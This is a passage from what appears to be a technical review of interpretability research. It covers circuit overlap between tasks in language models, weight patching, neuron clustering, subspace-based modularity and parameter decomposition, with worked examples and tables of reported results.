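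That test matters for interpreting the division into domains because adding up scores over hundreds of examples always produces a list of top neurons, even if each example relies on a different set. A researcher who studied the list for "addition" might understand what the examples have in common and still be unable to explain how the model adds 47 and 63. Han and colleagues also examined only MLP neurons, so the lists contain no attention heads. Two tasks with separate neurons may still use the same heads to move information.

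### Language and arithmetic

Arithmetic is a better test of whether format explains the overlap, because the same sum can be written in digits or words. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, traced circuits for ten tasks in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used EAP-IG but compared edges instead of heads and blocks, keeping the top 2.5% of edges.

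In one task, the model calculates "2 \* 1 + 3", and in another it calculates "two times one plus three". In a third, it converts the expression from digits to words without calculating anything. The circuits for the two calculation tasks had relatively high overlap, and the circuit for converting digits to words was most similar to the circuit for converting words to digits. This suggests that circuits don't depend mainly on the input, since the first and third tasks, which share the same expression in digits, would then have the most similar circuits.

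The table gives some of the cross-task faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B. Each row is a circuit, and each column is a task the researchers tested it on.

| Circuit found for | Arithmetic in digits | Arithmetic in words | Writing out an expression | Subject-verb agreement | Choosing "he" or "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
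| Writing out an expression | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

The circuit found for arithmetic in words works as well on digits as the circuit found for digits, which is good evidence that the two formats share a mechanism. This makes format a less likely explanation for the overlap among the arithmetic tasks that Han and colleagues tested, but it doesn't show whether format explains the overlap for physical or social reasoning.

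Kisako and colleagues conclude that language and arithmetic have largely separate circuits. Arithmetic circuits are useless for agreement and pronouns, which supports this conclusion. The evidence is weaker in the other direction, because the agreement circuit scores 0.24 on arithmetic, 40% of the arithmetic circuit's own score. This may be because the model needs some of the same connections to read any prompt. Testing a random circuit of the same size would show how much of that score almost any set of connections could reach.

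The researchers also looked for a shared circuit where it seemed most likely, in working out the structure of an expression or a sentence. Linguists have long noted that both nest smaller units inside larger ones. One task asks which part of "6 + 2 \* 5" to calculate first, and another asks for the main word of the smallest phrase in a sentence such as "many students study". In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for expressions scored 0.14 on sentences, and the circuit for sentences scored 0.18 on expressions, compared with 0.69 and 0.57 for each task's own circuit. The circuits for calculating were not good at finding the first step either, so the model may not work out an expression's structure before calculating it.

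Some of these results depended on the size of the circuit. The circuit for writing out expressions scored 0.48 on arithmetic in digits, most of what the arithmetic circuit achieved, although writing out an expression involves no calculation. The smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on writing out expressions was much less useful for other tasks, so the larger one had probably included connections that writing out an expression doesn't require.

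Kisako and colleagues warn that low overlap does not prove independence. Two circuits may share only a few edges, but those edges may be essential to both, like the single shared connection in the five-weight network from the introduction.

### The same heads in different roles

High overlap can also mislead, because a shared part may do different things in different tasks. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three facts about which of three points have arrows between them, then changed only the question. For example, Fact 1 might state that an arrow runs from A to B and Fact 2 that none runs from B to C, and the model has to report whether one of these arrows exists.

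The researchers followed the same few attention heads under both questions. To see which fact a head responded to, they changed one fact at a time and measured how much the head's output changed. They could also switch the question without changing the text by calculating the average difference between the model's early activations for the two questions and adding it while the model read the prompt.

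With this edit, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B answered the question the edit indicated, instead of the one in the text, on all 512 prompts where the two questions have different answers. On another 512 prompts where the answers are the same, the edit did no harm. The edit also changed which fact the heads responded to. In one late head in Gemma, the share of the response due to Fact 2 rose by 97 percentage points, from almost none to almost all.

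The heads' effects on later parts of the model also changed. In the smallest of five models, one head's influence on a later head more than doubled when the question changed from one about a two-step path to one about a direct arrow, while its influence on the residual stream near the end fell by about a fifth. A circuit diagram that lists only the heads would be the same for both questions.

The heads may not have different roles here. The questions are almost identical, and a head that looks up whichever fact the question asks about would respond to different facts while doing the same thing. The selected heads also contributed little to the final answer, since restoring one of them to its state before the edit reversed at most 1.6% of the edit's effect. Mohapatra and Bassett do show that explaining two tasks requires describing what the shared parts respond to and where their output goes,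 not just listing them.

### Where the ability is stored

The circuits in these studies are based on activations, which show where a signal passes through the model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching* that a part may look important because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier parts, even if the ability is stored elsewhere. Someone who wants to change the weights needs to know where the ability is stored.

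Their method requires two versions of the same model, such as one before and one after training to follow instructions. The researchers copy the weights of a single head or neuron from the trained version into the original, keep the input the same, and check whether the original's internal state moves toward the trained version's state when it follows an instruction. For example, if the trained version scores 0.8 on this measure, the original scores 0.2, and copying the weights raises the original's score to 0.35, that head or neuron recovers a quarter of the difference.

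Sun and colleagues found that the parts that seem to store the ability are mainly in early layers. Attention heads in the middle layers collect and route the signal, and later parts turn it into a response. They also used the scores to decide how to combine several specialized models into one, and the resulting models performed better on average than those made with the other methods they tried. This suggests that the scores contain useful information about the weights.

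Two tasks could therefore be stored in different weights and still share the heads that route their signals, in which case circuits based on activations would overlap. The general-purpose heads that Li and Subramani found in all six circuits may be an example, but nobody has compared overlaps between tasks using weight patching. Weight patching also finds only where two versions of a model differ, so it would miss an ability that the original model already has.

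### Removing one ability

To remove an ability from a model, such as giving instructions for making a weapon, one needs to find a part that this ability depends on and other abilities do not. Li and Subramani's results suggest that whole attention heads and MLP blocks are too large for this. Li and Subramani also cite earlier evidence that finding where a model stores a fact does not reliably show where to edit it, and that edits often change unrelated facts.

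Neurons are a better target, but the results of Han and colleagues suggest that removing a whole domain is easier than removing a single task. Targeting the neurons for one formal-reasoning task lowered scores on the other formal-reasoning tasks by 32 points and on tasks in other domains by only 3. An engineer who tried to remove one kind of arithmetic would probably also damage the model's other arithmetic and some of its logic and coding.

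Those figures also overstate the effect of deleting the neurons. Han and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with values that point to the wrong answer, which is possible in an experiment but not in a deployed model. When they instead set the neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, scores fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points on related tasks, depending on the domain, and by less than 1 point on unrelated tasks. The effect was still selective, but the model kept most of its ability on the related tasks.

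Removing more neurons would do more damage to both the target task and everything else, as the table of cutoffs shows. If different examples of a task use different neurons, deleting only the neurons that recur across examples may leave the ability intact, as happened with the indirect-object task. An engineer would therefore have to test the edited model on new examples of the target task, on closely related tasks and on unrelated ones.

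Li and Subramani note that their findings apply less directly to methods that change directions in a model's activations instead of whole parts of the model. A direction can involve many neurons, each only partly, so two tasks might be separable by direction even when they use the same neurons.

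## Separating tasks that share neurons

Two tasks can be separable even though they use exactly the same neurons. Suppose, for example, that one neuron computes *a* + *b* and another computes *a* − *b*. Task A is to report *a*, which is half the sum of the two activations, and task B is to report *b*, which is half their difference. The table shows the case where *a* = 3 and *b* = 4.

| What we remove | Activations | Report of *a* | Report of *b* |
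|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 and −1 | 3 | 4 |
| First neuron | 0 and −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second neuron | 7 and 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| The direction that carries *a* | 4 and −4 | 0 | 4 |
| The direction that carries *b* | 3 and 3 | 3 | 0 |

Removing either neuron spoils both answers. But raising *a* by 1 raises both activations by 1, while raising *b* by 1 raises the first activation and lowers the second. On a graph with one axis per neuron, these changes are perpendicular arrows at 45 degrees to the axes. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the position along one new axis depends only on *a* and the position along the other only on *b*, so we can remove either quantity and leave the other intact. A direction like this, or a set of several, is called a subspace. The two quantities can be completely separated because, unlike in superposition, there are as many neurons as quantities.

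Methods that sort whole neurons into groups can't find this separation. Researchers tried several such methods before they began to change the axes.

### Clustering neurons by their connections

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats a network as a graph in which the size of each weight, ignoring its sign, is the strength of a connection. A good division puts strongly connected neurons in the same cluster. The measure is

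n-cut = sum over all clusters of (strength of connections leaving the cluster / total connection strength of its neurons)

The n-cut divided by the number of clusters is roughly the share of connection strength that runs between clusters, so a lower n-cut means a more modular network.

The researchers trained networks with four hidden layers on small images, deleted 90% of the weights and divided each network into four clusters. They then compared each network with 320 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffled copies, as did seven of the ten trained on handwritten digits and one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10. Training with dropout raised the count to ten for digits and nine for CIFAR-10, and the count for clothing stayed at ten.

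The clusters were still far from separate. Even in the clothing networks trained with dropout, which had the lowest average n-cut, about 43% of the connection strength was between clusters, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, tested whether clusters form because parts of a network compute different things. They placed two pictures side by side and trained networks to add the two class numbers, which should encourage the networks to process each half separately. These networks were more clusterable than networks that saw two pictures of the same class, but only relative to their shuffled copies, not in absolute terms.

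A cluster of connections need not correspond to a task. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) removed clusters one layer at a time and compared the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size. An unusually large number of clusters were important to the network's accuracy. But in every network they tested this way, removing a cluster typically affected the image classes more evenly than removing a random group did, so the clusters were not specialized for particular classes.

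The result also depends on how similarity is defined. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) grouped neurons by how they respond to inputs and, separately, by how they affect outputs. The two groupings had little in common. Even a perfect measure of similarity would not help with *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, because clustering puts each neuron in one group and both neurons serve both tasks equally.

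### Giving each neuron a share in several tasks

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition*, had already dropped the requirement that each neuron belong to one group. They describe each hidden neuron with a list of numbers. Some measure how much the neuron's activation changes when an input is replaced by its average, and the others measure how much each output changes when the neuron is replaced by its average. These lists form the rows of a table *V*, which the method approximates as a product:

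*V* ≈ *T* × *U*

Each row of *U* describes one "task" by the inputs it uses and the outputs it affects. Each row of *T* gives one neuron's share in each task, such as 0.7 in one and 0.3 in another. None of the numbers may be negative, so tasks can only add to one another.

Watanabe and colleagues first tested the method on data from three small, independent networks. They trained one network on all the data, and the method divided it into three tasks that largely matched the original networks. In a network that predicted the prices of taro, radishes and carrots, one task used taro prices from one month and one year earlier to predict the prices of taro and radishes. The researcher has to choose the number of tasks, and the method doesn't show which input values lead to which outputs.

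Shares are more flexible than clusters, but they don't solve the two-neuron example either. Both neurons respond to *a* and *b* and affect both reports. If *a* and *b* vary independently, the two neurons get identical lists, because the method records the size of each effect but drops its sign, and only the sign distinguishes *a* + *b* from *a* − *b*.

### Three levels of modularity

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for new axes instead of grouping the neurons. They multiply the list of activations *h* by a matrix *Q* and divide the result into three blocks:

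*Qh* = (block for task A, block for task B, residual)

The residual holds everything that belongs to neither block. The level of modularity depends on how freely *Q* may change the axes, and each level includes the one before it.

| Level | What *Q* may do | Two neurons it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-level | Reorder the neurons (a permutation) | *a* and *b* |
| Orthogonal | Rotate the axes | *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* |
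| Linear | Also stretch and tilt the axes, within a limit | *a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b* |

In the last example, the arrows for *a* and *b* are only about 18 degrees apart, so no rotation can align both with perpendicular axes. A linear map can still separate them, because twice the first activation minus the second is *a*, and the second minus the first is *b*.

The limit applies to the condition number, which is the ratio of the most the map stretches any direction to the least it stretches any direction. It is 1 for a rotation and about 7 for this example. If the neurons carried *a* + *b* and *a* + 1.01*b*, it would be about 400. Recovering *b* would then require multiplying the small difference between the two values by 100, which would also multiply any noise in that difference by 100.

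For networks trained on explicit tasks, Saha and colleagues adjust *Q* to minimize

error on task A using only block A + error on task B using only block B + λ × penalty

A linear readout produces the answers from each block, and the penalty keeps *Q* within its level. This objective makes each block sufficient for its own task but doesn't require the network to depend on that block, so the researchers test that dependence separately by ablation. At every time step, they convert the activations to the new axes, set one block to zero, convert back and let the network continue.

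The result they want is a double dissociation, in which removing each block harms only its own task. They measure it with the double-dissociation index:

DDI = max(0, smaller on-target drop − larger collateral drop)

When a task's block is removed, the on-target drop is the accuracy lost on that task, and the collateral drop is the accuracy lost on the other task. The formula uses the smaller on-target drop and the larger collateral drop, so one good result can't make up for a poor one.

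### Recurrent networks

One experiment used ten recurrent networks, which process their input over many time steps. Each network received noisy evidence about motion and color and had to report one of them, depending on a context signal. The table gives the average accuracy with a linear map.

| What the researchers removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on color |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
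| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Color block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The on-target drops are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points and the collateral drops are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. This is strong for a task with two possible answers, because a network reduced to guessing would still be right half the time. That limits the index to about 0.37 unless the network becomes worse than chance. Permutations and rotations gave an index near zero for every block size tested. The last row shows that both tasks also depend on the residual, so the blocks are only part of the mechanism.

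The main experiment used networks with 256 neurons that had learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues chose two tasks that should have little in common. One requires the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other to report which of two stimuli is stronger. They compared networks that use softplus, a smooth activation function with only positive outputs, to networks that use tanh, whose outputs range from −1 to 1.

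| Change of axes | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| None (neurons ranked by how much they vary in each task) | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks were modular at every level. In the tanh networks, using a learned permutation to choose neurons raised the index only to 0.08, but a rotation revealed a clear separation.

This fits an earlier paper. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) found that networks reuse patterns of activity across tasks, for example to remember a direction. It also found that clusters of neurons produce these patterns when activations can only be positive. A rotation generally mixes positive and negative values, so this restriction may favor solutions that line up with individual neurons.

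But the tanh and softplus solutions may differ by more than a rotation. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, compared tanh with ReLU and sigmoid on a similar motion-and-color task. ReLU and sigmoid networks suppressed the neurons that carried irrelevant evidence, while tanh networks pushed these neurons to their maximum activation, where further input has almost no effect. Tolmachev and Engel did not test softplus, but their result is a reason not to attribute every difference between the tanh and softplus networks to the choice of axes.

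Closely related tasks barely separated. When both tasks made the same comparison but one had a delay between the stimuli, the highest index across all the linear settings tried was 0.05 for softplus and 0.00 for tanh. Adding a signal indicating which stimuli to ignore gave nearly the same result. New axes can therefore separate different computations that share neurons, but tasks that need the same computation remain entangled, much like language-model tasks from the same domain.

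### Images and sentences

For vision models, Saha and colleagues tried to separate an image's content from its style. They redrew 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 training images. Each image *x* has a partner *x*⁺ with the same content in another style. The objective for the content block is to minimize the average of

−log( exp(sim(*x*, *x*⁺)/τ) / sum over other images *x*⁻ of exp(sim(*x*, *x*⁻)/τ) )

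Here sim is the similarity of two images in that block, and τ controls how much weight the objective gives to the most similar images. Training places images of the same scene close together, and a corresponding objective for the style block does the same for images in the same style.

The researchers tested Swin Base, a vision transformer, on 100 new scenes in 100 new styles. For each image, they found its 99 nearest neighbors in each block and counted how many shared its style or content. The style ratio below is the share of same-style neighbors in the style block divided by their share in the content block. The content ratio is the share of same-content neighbors in the content block divided by their share in the style block. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

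| Change of axes | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Several other types of vision model gave similar results, but ResNets did not. In ResNet-50, both ratios were below 1.2 even with a linear map.

In language models, the researchers separated a sentence's grammar from its meaning. They trained the blocks on paraphrases and on sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. In each test, a block had to pick out one paraphrase from among 70 grammatical matches, or one grammatical match from among 70 paraphrases. The scores below, for GPT-2 XL, are the right block's accuracy minus the other block's, divided by the right block's accuracy.

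| Change of axes | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Linear map | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Saha and colleagues note that the result for meaning is not entirely surprising, because paraphrases often share words. The result for grammar is more impressive, because the matching sentences share few words.

In their abstract, Saha and colleagues describe both separations as dissociations under ablation, but these experiments measured retrieval. They did not test whether the model could still recognize textures without the content block, or understand a sentence without the grammar block. They name such behavioral tests as a next step.

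In the paper's motion-and-color experiment, an older method found single directions that predicted the strength of the motion and color evidence well, with an *R*² of about 0.77 for each, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Yet removing either direction lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so information can be easy to read from a direction that the network hardly depends on. The image and sentence results therefore show that those models store two kinds of information separably, while the recurrent network results provide evidence that those networks use the two kinds separately.

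### Can the search create the separation?

A more flexible map has more chances to find a separation. Reordering 256 neurons allows only a finite number of maps, while a rotation has 32,640 adjustable numbers and a general linear map has 65,536. If the map were unrestricted, finding a separation would prove nothing. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network. In its experiments, such maps worked almost perfectly even on networks with random weights, and they still worked on new data, so success on held-out examples is not enough to show that a separation is meaningful.

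Saha and colleagues use only linear maps, and they ran several controls:

| Control | Result | Result with the real labels and learned map |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear maps with the same amounts of stretching, motion and color | DDI of 0.001 | DDI of 0.26 |
| Maps trained on shuffled answers, motion and color | DDI of 0.01 | DDI of 0.26 |
| Maps trained on shuffled style and content labels, Swin Base | Ratios close to 1 | Ratios of 16.1 and 5.3 |

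They also tried to separate the content of a digit image from the digit's category. The content determines the category, so this should be impossible, and the method did fail.

These controls are good evidence that linear maps can't separate arbitrary labels, but weaker evidence about whether training produced the separation found in the vision and language models. Shuffled labels don't correspond to anything in the images, whereas style and content are real differences that even an untrained network might preserve in separable form. Repeating the search on untrained models would test this, as it did for learned masks, but the controls don't include it. The limit on distortion was also loose for some of the learned vision maps, which had condition numbers of about 10,000.

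The evidence is stronger for the recurrent networks because the researchers calculated the index on 500 new trials per task, with the network running. The way they chose the maps could still exaggerate the index. Every 100 rounds of training, they estimated how selectively the blocks affected accuracy, and they kept the map with the best estimate. The linear search also started from the finished rotation, so by this estimate it could never do worse than the rotation. Some of the improvement from one level to the next may therefore come from the selection procedure. But the procedure can't easily explain the jump from 0.00 to 0.37 in tanh networks, because it did so badly on related tasks.

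Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* how much a search can inflate an effect. They studied methods that learn which part of a language model's activations to copy from one input to another. In a small model that judged movie reviews, copying one learned direction had three times the effect of copying all the activations. The effects of copying perpendicular parts separately approximately add up to the effect of copying them all, so the remaining directions must have shifted the answer the opposite way by about twice the full effect. The learned direction's effect was so large mainly because training rewarded large effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the full effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

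Copying activations along a learned direction can activate a mechanism the network was not using. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), this happens when the direction combines a disconnected part, which varies between inputs but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but normally stays constant. Suppose two inputs differ by 2 in the disconnected part and not at all in the dormant part. Copying activations from one input to the other along the diagonal between the two parts changes each part by 1. The dormant part now affects the output, although neither input alone would have changed that part.

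Saha and colleagues set blocks to zero instead of copying activations, so a block may matter only because it supplies a constant signal, as the capital-city neurons in Qwen3-0.6B do. Patching in the block's value from another trial of the same task would help rule this out.

Finding a subspace also leaves most of the computation unexplained. In the motion-and-color networks, 15 directions per block were enough for a clear separation, but each direction can combine all 256 neurons, and a person would still have to work out what it represents. An engineer could use the subspaces to disrupt one computation and spare another without understanding either. Nor do the subspaces identify which weights perform the computation. Other researchers address that question by splitting the weights into parameter components.

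## Splitting a network's weights into additive components

Parameter decomposition expresses a network's weights as a sum of components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. The value of a single weight can be split across many components, whereas learned masks and circuits keep or remove whole weights, neurons or heads. Those methods also start with a task that a researcher has named, while parameter decomposition finds components without a list of tasks and researchers work out afterwards what each one does.

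### One matrix in two parts

A layer's weights form a matrix with one row per output and one column per input. Suppose a layer has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so that it turns the inputs *x1* and *x2* into 2*x1* + *x2* and *x1* + 2*x2*. This matrix is the sum of two others:

1.5 × [rows (1, 1) and (1, 1)] + 0.5 × [rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)]

The sum part adds the inputs and sends 1.5 times the total to both outputs. The difference part calculates *x1* − *x2*, adds half of it to one output and subtracts half from the other.

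| Input | Sum part | Difference part | Whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (3, 1) | (6, 6) | (1, −1) | (7, 5) |

On the input (1, 1), the difference part contributes nothing, so we could delete all or half of it without changing the output. But both parts use all four entries of the matrix, so a mask that keeps some entries and deletes others can't separate them. The split uses the same 45-degree change of axes that separated *a* + *b* from *a* − *b*, but it divides the weights rather than the activations.

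The best split depends on the inputs. If the layer received only (1, 0) and (0, 1), it would be better to split the matrix by column, into [rows (2, 0) and (1, 0)] and [rows (0, 1) and (0, 2)]. Each input would then require only one part, whereas getting the right output for (1, 0) from the sum and difference parts requires both.

All four parts have rank one, meaning each computes a single number from the input and adds fixed multiples of it to the outputs. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one parts that add up to it.

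### Four requirements

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* sets out four requirements for a good decomposition. The components must add up to the original weights. Each input must require as few of them as possible. Removing the unneeded components, completely or partly and in any combination, must leave the output nearly unchanged. Each component must be simple.

Without the requirement about combinations, we could cheat by inventing, for each training example, a component that reproduces the right output by itself, then adding a last component to make the total match the original weights. Each example would need only one component, but the decomposition would be a table of memorized answers unrelated to how the network works. Such a decomposition fails once we leave some of the other components in, because they interfere with the answer.

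The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. If components 1 and 2 account for the output on one input, and components 2 and 5 account for it on another, then components 1, 2 and 5 together should give the right output on both. In principle, researchers could start with single inputs and build up to an explanation of the whole network.

### Attribution-based decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component is a full set of weights for the network, and training adjusts all the components to reduce three losses:

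- Faithfulness: the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
- Minimality: the difference between the original output and the output with only the *k* most influential components. The method estimates influence from gradients, as attribution patching does.
- Simplicity: the sum of |λ|^*p* over the singular values λ of the components in use, with *p* between 0 and 1.

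A matrix can be split into rank-one parts along perpendicular directions, and its singular values are the strengths of those parts. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), they are 3 and 1. Penalizing a component's singular values pushes it toward low rank.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One was the network that stores five features in two dimensions as a pentagon. Each feature uses one column of the weight matrix, so the components should match the five columns. The components' directions were almost exactly right, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 is a perfect match), but their magnitudes were about 11% too small. Standard ways of factoring a matrix could not have found these five components, because they return no more parts than the matrix's rank, which is at most two for a matrix with two rows.

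Another network had to calculate *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. The method found a component for each input, even though each calculation used several neurons and each neuron contributed to several calculations. Braun and colleagues deleted half of the components at random. This caused a large error if the component for the active input was among those deleted, but otherwise barely changed the output. Some components also contributed to the calculation for another input, and this happened more often when the researchers spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

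### Random removal

Attribution-based decomposition was impractical for larger networks. A hundred components take up a hundred times as much memory as the network itself. The researcher also has to choose *k* without knowing how many components an input needs, and the method worked only for a narrow range of settings. Gradients can give inaccurate estimates of which components matter.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. They replaced the full-size components with subcomponents, which are rank-one matrices that each belong to a single layer. A subcomponent of a 768 × 768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers to store instead of 589,824. Small additional networks replace both *k* and the gradient estimates. For each input, they predict every subcomponent's causal importance *g*, a number between 0 and 1. During training, the computer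 multiplies each subcomponent by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays complete, one with 0.95 can lose up to 5% of its strength, and one with 0 can lose any amount. The total loss is

faithfulness + β₁ × (output error with random removal in all layers) + β₂ × (output error with random removal in one layer at a time) + β₃ × (sum of *g*^*p*)

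The last term lowers every importance, while the output errors raise the importance of components whose removal makes the output worse. Training a learned mask involves a similar trade-off, but the mask is fixed for a whole task, while these importances change with every input.

On the pentagon network, the new method recovered the directions perfectly and the sizes to within 1%. Bushnaq and colleagues also tried a harder version, with an extra matrix in the middle that leaves both dimensions unchanged. That matrix has rank two, so it should yield two subcomponents however many the method is allowed to use. The new method found two, while the older one failed.

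On the network with 50 neurons, both methods divided the weights leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one per input, but they gave different results for the weights leading out. The older method divided these into about 100 parts, while the newer one found 50 subcomponents that were active together on every input, which makes them a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues had not been sure in advance which answer was right, but they believe the newer one is and attribute the older result to a poor choice of *k*.

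### First tests on transformers

In November 2025, Christensen and Smith adapted the method to text in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. A word can matter in one place but not another, so they let the importance function compare positions in the text.

Christensen and Smith first trained a two-layer transformer to find an earlier marker in a sequence and repeat the token that followed it. The expected mechanism has two steps. In the first layer, the token after the marker picks up the information that it follows a marker. In the second layer, a later copy of the marker finds this token and copies it. The decomposition recovered both steps, using one subcomponent in each attention matrix except the second layer's value matrix, which needed 11. They think this is because that matrix has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens.

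They then applied the method to GPT-2 small using two sentences, stating that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. Together, the sentences needed 96 subcomponents. In the first MLP block, two were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Removing these subcomponents from the original model made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on other examples. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected only the link from athlete to sport.

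The edit is good evidence that these directions matter when GPT-2 recalls the two facts. But the decomposition explains very little of GPT-2, because a subcomponent counts as unneeded if the model can complete those two sentences without it, whatever that subcomponent does on other text.

### Searching for the worst combination

Random removal can miss the combinations that do the most harm. Suppose a network has 1,000 parts that a given input doesn't need, and half of them each raise a score by 0.01 while the other half each lower it by 0.01. Removing a random amount of each part typically shifts the score by about 0.1, because the changes mostly cancel, but removing only the 500 parts that lower the score raises it by 5.

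This was a serious problem in language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that after training with random removal alone, a deliberate search could find combinations of parts to remove that made the output worse than random. The paper's method, adversarial parameter decomposition, includes this search in training. At each step, an optimizer searches for the most harmful way to remove the supposedly unneeded parts, and training adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to withstand it.

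The researchers also noticed that some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs. The penalty on importance didn't encourage separating the jobs, because dividing them between two subcomponents doesn't lower the total. They therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the frequency of use. For a subcomponent needed *s* times in a batch of text, the penalty is proportional to *s* × log₂(1 + *s*). This expression is about 25.4 for one subcomponent needed 8 times, but totals 18.6 for two subcomponents needed 4 times each.

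| Loss term | Requirement it serves |
|---|---|
| Output error under the most harmful removals found | Unneeded parts can go in any combination |
| Output error under random removals | The same, and it keeps training from stalling early on |
| Sum of importances | Each input needs few parts |
| Extra penalty on frequent use | Each part is simple |
| Squared size of the remainder | The parts add up to the original weights |

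The remainder in the last row is the part of each matrix that the subcomponents don't cover. Including it makes the sum exact, but the method always treats it as unneeded, so the network's output should not depend on it.

### A small language model in 10,000 parts

The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million parameters, and left out the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. The method had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used only 9,972. On average, the model needed 205 of these, or about 2%, at each position in a text.

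The 205 parts are a small share of the total, but each consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so together they contain between 315,000 and 787,000 numbers. The model therefore still isn't simulatable, even for a single token.

The next table shows how well the model predicts text using different parts of its weights. The loss is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

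| What remains | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random removal of unneeded parts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

An increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 lowers the typical probability of the correct token from about 6.7% to 5.3%. The reduced model still writes similar text, but a model only 12% of the way through training lacks much of what the finished model has learned. The decomposition may therefore explain common behavior better than the finer abilities learned late in training.

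The worst-case results are weaker. KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore ruins the model's output.

### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a wide network that imitates an MLP block using units that are mostly inactive, so that a researcher can study the few active ones. The researchers trained two kinds for comparison, one that imitates each layer separately and one whose units can write to several layers. They replaced all four MLP blocks at once and measured how much the loss rose. For any given number of active parts, parameter decomposition raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder, whether the researchers counted parts per matrix, parts per block or total parameters in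 use.

But they had trained the transcoders to imitate each layer and the decomposition to reproduce the final output, which the test also measured. When they gave all the methods matching objectives, the decomposition's clear lead disappeared. It still had one advantage, since its performance depended less on using the same procedure in training and testing.

To compare how easy the parts are to interpret, the researchers showed a language model several text excerpts that activate the same part and one that does not, and asked it to find the intruder. The intruder should be easier to spot when the part is more coherent. When the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, subcomponents scored about as well as units from transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than units from transcoders trained on the final output.

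The largest difference was in the number of parts. Larger transcoders tend to split one general unit into many specialized ones, so the count depends on the size the researcher chooses. Parameter decomposition used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents whether it had room for half or four times as many as in the main experiment. (This count excludes rarer subcomponents included in the figure of 9,972.) Splitting a mechanism does not help in parameter decomposition, because the specialized pieces would interfere with each other when random or harmful removals left some of them in. The stable count makes it more plausible that the parts reflect something in the model.

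### Attention behaviors spread over several heads

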